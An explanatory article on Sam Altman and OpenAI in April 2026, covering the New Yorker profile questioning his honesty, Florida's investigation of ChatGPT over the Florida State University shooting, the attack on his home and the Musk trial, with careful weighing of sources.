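# Sam Altman in April 2026: the New Yorker profile and Florida's investigation of ChatGPT

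## What happened in the week of 6 April 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between Monday 6 April and Friday 10 April 2026, he and the company were in the news for five reasons. OpenAI published a paper on how governments should prepare for much more capable AI. The New Yorker published a long investigation of whether Altman can be trusted. Axios, a US news site, reported that OpenAI would offer something new to selected partners only. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of the company. Then someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

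Of the week's events, the Florida investigation had the longest-lasting legal consequences. It dealt in part with a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and the questions that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly asked ChatGPT beforehand. Twelve days after announcing it, the attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and lawsuits followed. Ikner has pleaded not guilty and has not stood trial, so his role in the shooting and ChatGPT's both remain allegations.

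### Altman's company and Florida's attorney general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for research and products. Under a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of people other than its shareholders.

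According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business when the reorganisation closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the business through special voting rights rather than the size of its stake. These rights let it appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time. Altman sits on the Foundation's board alongside seven independent directors. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also serve on the board of the business, so the two boards that can dismiss Altman have largely the same members, including Altman himself.

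The company was also very large by that spring. On 31 March 2026, six days before the week in question, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It put its revenue at $2 billion a month and ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, of whom over 50 million were paying subscribers. "Committed" is the right word for the money. As Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) explained, Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching a technological milestone. Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. (The ownership percentages above date from before this round.)

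Governor Ron DeSantis appointed James Uthmeier, the Republican who opened the Florida investigation, as the state's attorney general in February 2025. Uthmeier had previously served DeSantis as general counsel and then as chief of staff, according to his official biography on the Florida Attorney General's Office's page *Attorney General James Uthmeier*. In April 2026 he held the post by appointment and faced an election that November. He won a four-year term on 3 November, defeating the Democrat Jose Javier Rodriguez, as Brutus and Staletovich (2026) reported in *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*. An election year gives any attorney general a reason to publicize investigations, but that has no bearing on whether the accusations are right.

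OpenAI had already dealt with state attorneys general. It spent nearly a year in talks with those of California and Delaware before it completed the 2025 reorganisation.

### From Monday to Friday

On Monday 6 April OpenAI released a 13-page policy blueprint, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First". The blueprint is about superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Its proposals range from creating a public wealth fund to building the electricity grid faster, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that day. In an accompanying post, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

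The New Yorker published its profile of Altman online the same day, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised it by that evening. The profile, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", is by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It runs to about 16,000 words, according to the introduction to a podcast interview with them, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for the profile. One, an OpenAI board member, said Altman had "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" about the consequences of deceiving someone.

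On Tuesday Anthropic, a rival AI company, announced that it would give its new model, Mythos Preview, only to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity firms because the model was so good at hacking. On Wednesday OpenAI published a second policy document, a framework for preventing the use of AI in child sexual abuse. It drew up the framework with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and an AI task force of the Attorney General Alliance.

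On Thursday 9 April, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of companies. The product was to go out through Trusted Access for Cyber, an invitation-only programme that OpenAI had started in February for organisations doing defensive security work. Many people read an earlier version of the story, which wrongly said that OpenAI was about to release a new model only to a small set of companies, much as Anthropic had done two days before. Axios then corrected both the headline and the story. The corrected version, *Scoop* (2026), describes the product as separate from OpenAI's forthcoming model, known internally as "Spud". It was still unclear how OpenAI would release Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies* sets out both versions.

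Later events supported the correction, though the first version was closer to the truth than a retraction might suggest. On 14 April OpenAI began offering some members of that programme GPT-5.4-Cyber. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) described it as a new model for finding security flaws in software, with fewer constraints on how users may probe it for that purpose. So OpenAI did restrict a model, but it was, as the name indicates, a specialised relative of GPT-5.4, which was already on general sale. OpenAI made no decision to keep its next flagship from the public.

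Uthmeier made his announcement on the same Thursday, in a video on X, though one local station placed it on Wednesday. The post itself, reproduced in WTXL's *AG Uthmeier opens investigation into ChatGPT, OpenAI* (2026), is dated Thursday 9 April. Bloomberg's news item, Fabbro (2026), *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, is time-stamped 3:12 p.m. UTC that day, which is late morning in Florida.

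Besides the shooting, Uthmeier spoke of suicide and self-harm among minors, child sexual abuse material, and the possibility that China's government could exploit OpenAI's data. He said subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) were coming. His office would not say whether the investigation was civil or criminal, according to Caputo's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). When the criminal investigation opened on 21 April, Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) described the earlier investigation as civil. OpenAI replied that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent and respond in a safe and appropriate way" and that it would cooperate, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*.

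Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home early on Friday 10 April, four days after the profile and less than 24 hours after Uthmeier's video. Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026) reported the attack that day in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, along with OpenAI's statement that nobody was hurt. Police put the time at about 4 a.m., according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

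### The shooting of 17 April 2025

Shortly before noon on Thursday 17 April 2025, a gunman drove up to the busy student union at Florida State University, a public university in Tallahassee with more than 40,000 students. He aimed a shotgun at a student, but it failed to fire. He went back to the car for a handgun and opened fire at 11:57, first on the lawn outside and then in and around the building. About three minutes after the first shot, a campus police officer ended the attack by shooting Ikner, then a 20-year-old student at the university, in the jaw. The handgun belonged to Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

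Two men died. Robert Morales, 57, ran the campus dining service. Tiru Chabba, 45, a father of two from Greenville, South Carolina, was a regional vice president of Aramark Collegiate Hospitality, a food-service contractor, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

News reports differ on how many others were hurt. CBS News, Caputo and Michigan Public all give five, while the Associated Press, in Schneider (2026), *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, gives six wounded. On the afternoon of the shooting, the university's police chief reported that five surviving victims had gunshot wounds and a sixth person was injured while running away. The figure of five therefore probably includes only the survivors who were shot, and the figure of six includes everyone hurt except the suspect. A third figure, seven, includes Ikner.

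A grand jury indicted Ikner in May 2025 on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. Those seven counts are unrelated to the seven mentioned above, and a charge of attempted murder does not require that the victim was wounded. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

Ikner's trial has been postponed several times. It was moved to March 2026 after a change of defence lawyer, and then to October 2026. In August 2026 the court delayed it again, to 8 June 2027, after the defence cited the volume of evidence and concerns about Ikner's mental health. Jack Campbell, the state attorney whose office is prosecuting, told WTXL that prosecutors will need time to respond if the defence brings in new experts or opinions, and that he would rather allow the time now than risk trouble on appeal. He expects the trial to last perhaps three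 weeks, with hundreds of potential witnesses. As of early December 2026, June 2027 was still the latest reported date. The civil cases and the criminal investigation of OpenAI have gone ahead for months without a verdict on the shooting.

### Which events were connected

The clearest causal link in the week is from Ikner's chat logs, the stored record of his messages to ChatGPT and its answers, to Uthmeier's video. The shooting was almost a year old by then, but WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, had since obtained the logs from the state attorney's office, and lawyers for Morales's family had said they planned to sue. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* carried that story. The Washington Times (2026) reported that relatives of the victims accused the chatbot of having coached the suspect, and that the attorney general's office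 then opened its investigation. Uthmeier's phrase "we've also learned" is consistent with that order.

The Tallahassee chat logs look like the trigger for the investigation, but Uthmeier already had several other grounds for it. The complaints about suicide, minors and Chinese access to data had nothing to do with the logs. Uthmeier also had a legislative aim. Earlier in the year, Florida's Senate had passed an "AI Bill of Rights" that DeSantis backed, with new consumer protections, but the bill stalled in the House. In the same video, Uthmeier called on lawmakers to act quickly and give his office more power.

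It is harder to tell why the blueprint and the profile appeared on the same Monday. An article of 16,000 words built on more than 100 interviews takes many months, so the profile cannot have been a response to the blueprint. The blueprint could have been a response to the profile, because reporters normally put their findings to a subject before publication and OpenAI probably knew that the article was close. But nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the date for that reason, and a policy paper with a Washington programme attached also takes time to prepare.

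Mother Jones (2026) treated the week as a single story, in which the policy proposals "feel like a desperate PR move" by a company about to hold back a model that it feared. Its main evidence was the uncorrected Axios report, but OpenAI had not said that it would withhold its next model from the public. The magazine's broader complaint, that Altman praises regulation in public and lobbies against it in private, comes from the New Yorker profile and does not depend on the Axios report. Mother Jones also disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

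Anthropic's announcement on Tuesday clearly shaped how Axios framed its story on Thursday. It is less likely to have prompted OpenAI's plan, because the programme that would distribute the product had been running since February. Wednesday's child-safety framework, to which a group of attorneys general contributed, dealt with one of the subjects that Uthmeier raised a day later, but there is no sign that either step caused the other.

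The order of events does not show that the profile or Florida's investigation led to the attack on Altman's home. Authorities allege that the suspect travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman and had written about AI as a danger to humanity, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). People had that fear long before the profile or the investigation.

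## What did The New Yorker report about Sam Altman, and on what evidence?

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz collected many episodes in which people who worked with Altman say that he told them something untrue, or told two people opposite things. Some are trivial. Colleagues remembered him apparently claiming to be a champion ping-pong player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Other episodes concern safety reviews and contracts worth billions. Farrow and Marantz never claimed to have found one lie that settles whether Altman can be trusted. The memos that led to Altman's firing in 2023 do not contain "a single smoking gun", Marantz said in a New Yorker Radio Hour interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

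The profile's two most important sets of documents are the Sutskever memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor quoted the reporters' description of this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with some named and many anonymous sources.

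A month after the profile appeared, several of the people in it testified in federal court in Oakland, California, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accuses Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission. Readers can check parts of the profile against this sworn testimony.

### The Sutskever memos

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and a board member when he compiled the memos in 2023. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, one memo opens with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", and the first item is "Lying". The next items, which a lawyer for Musk read aloud at a deposition on 1 October 2025, are that Altman undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had wanted the board to dismiss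 Altman.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that Sutskever's memo on Altman is 52 pages long. He wrote another about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which may explain why the profile gives a higher total of about 70 pages. Sutskever sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, after at least one of them had asked him for screenshots. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

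Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer pressed Sutskever about his sources. Sutskever had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people the memo named as witnesses, because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

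The memo is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed, but much weaker evidence that each incident happened as he described it. Murati has since supported the general charge firsthand, in recorded testimony under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to Futurism (2026). But where the memo relies on Murati, her testimony is not independent confirmation of it.

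Altman denied the central accusation when he testified on 12 May. KEYT reported that he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings". He also said he had not known of some of the specific accusations.

### What Altman said about safety approvals

The directors who fired Altman alleged, among other things, that he had deceived them about safety procedures. Farrow told the Radio Hour that people accused Altman of misleading board members and executives about the safety testing a product required.

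The most detailed sworn testimony concerns whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. This panel reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the usual safety procedure. She checked with Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer. TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) quotes her as saying that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". By her account, she then made sure that the panel reviewed the model, to be safe.

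Sutskever's memo had a separate section on the episode, with a title that began "Lying to Mira", but he never spoke to Kwon about it. In 2025 he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, and that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

According to a trial report on SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly cited the legal department. She described a "culture of lying" that had spread to other company leaders. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed the earlier deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the directors to act.

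The directors say they had seen too many of these, though any one could be an honest mix-up about which rule applied to which model. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that she and her colleagues had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

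### The firing, the return and the inquiry

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and then said almost nothing more. Farrow said on the podcast Decoder, in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the directors would not take calls and had received legal advice that some of them now admit was bad. Even Satya Nadella, who ran OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, could not find out what had happened. People looked for the usual reasons for a sudden firing, such as embezzlement or a sex crime, and found none.

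Altman used the silence to tell investors that the board had dismissed him without solid grounds, and to convince people that the company would fall apart without him. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, staff revolted, Microsoft and other backers applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

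Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and then signed a letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. By his account, the remaining directors also held very brief talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which he opposed. He blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. None of this testimony retracts what he wrote in the memo, because the reason he gave for wanting Altman back had nothing to do with whether Altman had lied.

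Some investors who fought for Altman told Farrow and Marantz that they had acted on partial information and should have been more worried. One prominent investor, who gave Altman the benefit of the doubt at the time, now thinks nobody took him "out behind the woodshed" as firmly as was necessary. The investors' opinions differ, though, and Farrow said the profile quotes a range of them.

The departing directors made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it. WilmerHale's earlier investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, led to published reports of hundreds of pages. Farrow and Marantz confirmed that this time the lawyers wrote no report and gave their findings only in oral briefings. The public got a press release of about 800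 words, in which OpenAI described a breakdown in trust. OpenAI also announced in March 2024 that the inquiry had found that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal.

Accounts differ on who received the briefings. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge told them that this was a lie. Farrow thinks Altman's statement was untrue but allows that he may have been misinformed. The accusation that Altman lied rests on one unnamed source, and OpenAI could presumably settle the question by saying who attended. Farrow also says that Altman helped install the two directors who oversaw the inquiry. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about their independence, he said he knew of no reason to doubt it, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

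A second dispute concerns the vote on converting OpenAI from its original nonprofit form. A director apparently wanted to vote no, a lawyer in the meeting warned that doing so could attract too much scrutiny, and the company recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account.

### Amodei's notes and the safety promises

Amodei wrote his notes while he worked at OpenAI. His conclusion in them was blunt: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

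The most specific episode dates from 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause that Amodei had advocated. Under the clause, if another organisation came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Staff feared that Microsoft's money would override such commitments. Amodei therefore gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with that clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

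In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that a new provision gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed and kept denying it after Amodei read it aloud, according to Landymore's *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*.

Notes from the time are better evidence than memories seven years later, and the contract would show whether the provision was there. The conversation is harder to check. Amodei made the accusation, the denial comes from his own notes, and he now runs OpenAI's closest rival.

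The same difficulty affects a second confrontation, in which Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of working against him and named another executive as his source. They called in the executive, who denied saying so. Altman then denied saying it himself, according to someone who was there.

Farrow and Marantz also found an old proposal that Klonick, who interviewed them for the podcast Lawfare Daily, calls the "country plan". OpenAI leaders discussed selling artificial general intelligence, once it existed, to the highest international bidder, with the United States, China and Russia competing. Some employees threatened to resign, and one told the reporters that the plan was "insane". OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz said the company also argued that the discussions were about giving the technology away, not selling it. Nothing came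 of the plan, which is better evidence of how freely the early leadership speculated than of whether Altman tells the truth.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was to stop highly capable AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out. Farrow and Marantz report that the team received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware, and that OpenAI later dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who led it, had written to the board that the company was going off the rails on its safety mission.

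When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of such catastrophes, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman did not dispute the change of emphasis. He told them his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The company still publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework.

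### Y Combinator, Microsoft and the Pentagon

Altman's critics say he behaved the same way before OpenAI and outside it. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, a post on the blog Daring Fireball, quotes the profile's account of how he left Y Combinator in 2019. Several partners had complained about him to Paul Graham, the firm's founder. According to the profile, Graham once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Farrow and Marantz based this account on several founders and partners and on documents from the period. Altman says that Y Combinator never fired him and that he did not resist leaving.

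Graham has publicly disputed the account. He says that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, only asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. He also gives a different version of the remark about lying. In his version, a partner told him that some partners were unhappy, and he replied that Altman had said they were all happy, "so he was either out of touch or lying to us". That is a narrower complaint, and Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. *Daring Fireball* points out that Graham, despite his corrections, has not said that Altman is honest. Graham came a little closer in late April, when he wrote that he did not think Altman was less honest than Musk (The Ringer, 2026).

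More recent complaints come from unnamed senior executives at Microsoft. One said of Altman, "He has misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements." In their main example, from early 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed that Microsoft would be the exclusive cloud provider for its "stateless" models, which keep no memory between requests. The same day, OpenAI announced a $50 billion deal that made Amazon the exclusive reseller of its platform for AI agents. The Microsoft executives argue that OpenAI cannot deliver the platform without the models it had promised to Microsoft.

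OpenAI maintains that the two contracts are compatible. Microsoft's official statement was milder than its executives' remarks, saying the company was "confident that OpenAI understands and respects" its legal obligations. This looks like an ordinary commercial dispute over contract wording, and it shows bad faith only if Altman knew that the deals conflicted.

One of the executives said there was a "small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a swindler on the scale of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. Farrow said on Decoder that he was struck that others at Microsoft, when he called around, did not find the idea crazy. He said he did not take the remark as an accusation that Altman had committed the same crimes as those two men.

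The Pentagon dispute took place in February 2026. Anthropic was supplying AI to the US military but would not allow its Claude models to launch autonomous weapons or be used in mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a national security risk, President Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools, and Anthropic sued. Altman publicly backed Anthropic's position. Within days he had made a deal for OpenAI to replace it, according to the programme notes in Metacast's *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026). Marantz said that Altman had been privately negotiating for the same contract while voicing support for Anthropic.

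Both the public support and the deal are on the record, so this allegation depends less on anonymous sources than most of the others. Whether they show dishonesty depends on the deal's terms. If OpenAI insisted on the same two limits, Altman was opportunistic but not dishonest in supporting Anthropic's principle while taking its business. If OpenAI gave up the limits, his public support meant very little. Altman told the reporters, about his wider move away from caution, that people's views evolve and that he had adapted to changing circumstances. Farrow said Altman had put this "not totally unfairly".

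### The word "sociopathic"

The most widely repeated line in the profile comes from an unnamed OpenAI board member, who said that Altman is "unconstrained by truth" and combines two traits that rarely occur together. One is a strong wish to please and be liked by whoever he is dealing with. The other is "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for "the consequences that may come from ...".

The remark describes only how little Altman cares what happens after he deceives someone, and the speaker qualified it with "almost". It is a colleague's judgment, not a clinician's diagnosis. Landymore's headline, which has "inside sources" calling Altman a sociopath, omits the qualification. Farrow also omitted it at one point on Decoder, when he gave "He's a sociopath" as an example of what board members had told him.

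Farrow, one of the reporters, said on the Radio Hour that he came away "not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain". He thinks the behaviour is very likely rooted in conflict aversion. Altman gives a similar explanation, saying that he is a people-pleaser and that this has caused him trouble. Farrow also thinks Altman often believes what he is saying when he says it.

Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who was in Y Combinator's first group of founders with Altman in 2005, had used the same word as the board member. Not long before his death in 2013, Swartz warned several friends about Altman. He told one, "You need to understand that Sam can never be trusted," and called Altman "a sociopath" who "would do anything". He said this more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the later quarrels over the company cannot have shaped his view. But the account is secondhand, and nobody can now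 ask Swartz what he had seen.

Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member who spoke on the record, gave a milder reading. Altman is "not this Machiavellian villain", she said. In her view, he convinces himself of each new version of his sales pitch, to the point of "fecklessness", and is "too caught up in his own self-belief". If Yoon is right, many of his false statements were not lies, because he believed them when he made them, though that may not reassure a director or business partner who has to rely on his word.

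### Is "power-hungry" a fair summary?

In the passage that *Daring Fireball* reproduces, Farrow and Marantz write that "most of the people we spoke to" shared the judgment of Sutskever and Amodei that Altman has "a relentless will to power" which sets him apart even from industrialists who put their names on spaceships. Mother Jones paraphrased this fairly, writing that most of the more than 100 people interviewed described Altman as having an unrelenting drive for more power. But "relentless will to power" is the reporters' own summary of many conversations, and nobody outside The New Yorker can check how many people "most" refers to.

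In interviews after publication, the two reporters emphasised a different point. On the Radio Hour, Farrow described a majority who felt they could not rely on what Altman told them. The programme's host, David Remnick, asked whether Altman's ambition was to be the richest man in the world, and noted that Altman has said power interests him more than money. Farrow replied that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment".

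Older evidence for the drive comes from Graham, who wrote in 2008 that if you parachuted Altman onto an island full of cannibals and came back five years later, he would be the king. Graham's tone suggests admiration, and people in Silicon Valley often consider such a drive a virtue in a founder. Even Sutskever does not treat it as unique to Altman. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing such a person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

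Altman, however, told the jury that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are", and that he had resisted Musk's attempts to gain more control of the company. This testimony is better evidence of what he thought of Musk's ambitions than of what his own were.

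## How far can the portrait of Altman be trusted?

Farrow and Marantz leave little doubt that many people who worked closely with Altman stopped believing what he told them. They show less convincingly that he meant to deceive those people, and readers who weren't present can rarely tell whether he did.

### The sourcing

Farrow said in *Daring Fireball* that the reporting took more than a year and a half. On the New Yorker Radio Hour, he said the reporters had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. They also had papers that Sutskever and Amodei wrote while still working at OpenAI, before either knew how the quarrel would end.

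The complaints came from people with little in common. Swartz gave his warning before 2013, the Y Combinator partners complained in 2018, and the Microsoft executives were angry about a contract signed in 2026. An executive worried about cloud revenue has no obvious reason to tell the same story as a safety researcher. But not all of the accounts are independent. Sutskever's item about Y Combinator had come to him through Lightcap and then Murati, so it adds nothing to what the partners said.

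A few details come from documents rather than anyone's memory. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced in a blog post that Altman was becoming its chairman. It later edited the post to say he had left any formal position, and then deleted that statement. A regulatory filing still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he learned of that only much later.

Farrow and Marantz spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's sexual life, which Farrow said people in the industry repeat as common knowledge. They found no evidence and rejected the claims. Farrow told WNYC Studios that rivals were pushing them, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom Musk paid. Nearly a dozen officials, investors and competitors called Farrow to pass them on. The reporters deserve credit for rejecting the claims, but the episode also shows how many people with money at stake wanted to shape the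 article. Some of them may have supplied other stories that were harder to disprove.

Anonymous sourcing makes the portrait harder to trust. NonZero Newsletter described the profile as containing "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. A serving director or a Microsoft executive has good reason to stay unnamed, but readers can't judge the motives of someone they can't identify. The named critics have visible motives. Amodei runs OpenAI's closest rival, and Sutskever and Murati have each founded AI companies since leaving. Amodei's notes are more credible because they predate his company. Sutskever's memo also predates his, but he was already an opponent of Altman when he wrote it, for directors he hoped would dismiss him.

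One possible conflict of interest would give The New Yorker a reason to go easy on Altman. Its owner, Condé Nast, has a commercial deal with OpenAI, as the magazine's editor, David Remnick, told listeners.

In response to the complaint that the reporters never found decisive proof, Marantz argued that anything simple in the memos would have leaked long ago. That's plausible, since people in Silicon Valley had been guessing at their contents for more than two years. But the pattern the reporters describe is hard to judge. Two reporters who spend eighteen months asking about one man's honesty will collect many doubtful episodes, and nobody has investigated another technology executive in the same way. The closest comparison is Farrow's own experience of investigating many powerful people. He said he had never worked on a story in which such a diffuse complaint was so common, and that it was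 almost all people could talk about after meeting Altman. His impression carries some weight, but it isn't a systematic comparison.

The reporters' evidence that Altman changed his message is easier to check because it comes from his own published writing. In older blog posts, he warned that AI whose goals did not match humanity's could wipe people out, perhaps by accident, but in recent ones he promises cures for cancer. Remnick suggested that research might have made him less alarmed. Marantz replied that Altman could argue this but hadn't, and had instead redefined the "alignment problem" to mean something closer to social media feeds that tempt people to waste time. Marantz said that Altman was lying either then or now, but that doesn't follow. People change their minds, sometimes in ways that suit their interests, and Marantz's co-author thinks Altman usually believes what he is saying.

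The support of the staff and investors who fought for Altman's return in 2023 is weaker evidence in his favour than it seems, because few of them were in a position to judge whether he had misled the board. Sutskever had sent his memo to only three directors, so almost nobody who demanded Altman's return had read it. Sutskever himself signed the staff letter, but he did so to save the company. The revolt is good evidence that people thought OpenAI needed Altman.

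A blogger who pays for The New Yorker wrote in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) that there was "very little new here" and that the profile did not hold together, but did not identify an error in it.

### What the Musk trial added

Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. In his lawsuit he asked for changes to the company, including Altman's removal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Lawyers spent hours of the three-week trial on Altman's integrity, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

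The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest. Murati, Toner and McCauley criticised his candour under oath at the trial and faced legal risk if they lied, so their accounts are stronger evidence than an unattributed quotation in a magazine. But all three had been involved in the events of 2023, so the trial mostly put known critics on the record rather than revealing new ones.

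Under cross-examination, Altman acknowledged that he had "told the occasional lie". Most people could truthfully say the same, and this isn't a confession to any particular allegation.

The lawsuit also revealed documents that the reporters' readers had not seen. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, published part of an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability did. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new competitors to raise money. The motive is unflattering, but Altman stated it plainly to his directors a year before the board dismissed him for a lack of candour.

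OpenAI called Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, as a witness, and her testimony did not support his account of what the founders had promised him. That weakens his version of OpenAI's origins but has little bearing on what Sutskever or Amodei alleged.

The case ended on 18 May without a ruling on any of this. Nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

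Musk said he would appeal. In a post quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, he called the outcome "a calendar technicality", and he was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. He also wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", which no court has found. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest.

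### Altman's reply

Altman answered particular allegations for Farrow and Marantz before publication. He responded more generally in a blog post on Friday 10 April, hours after the attack on his home. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted the post at length.

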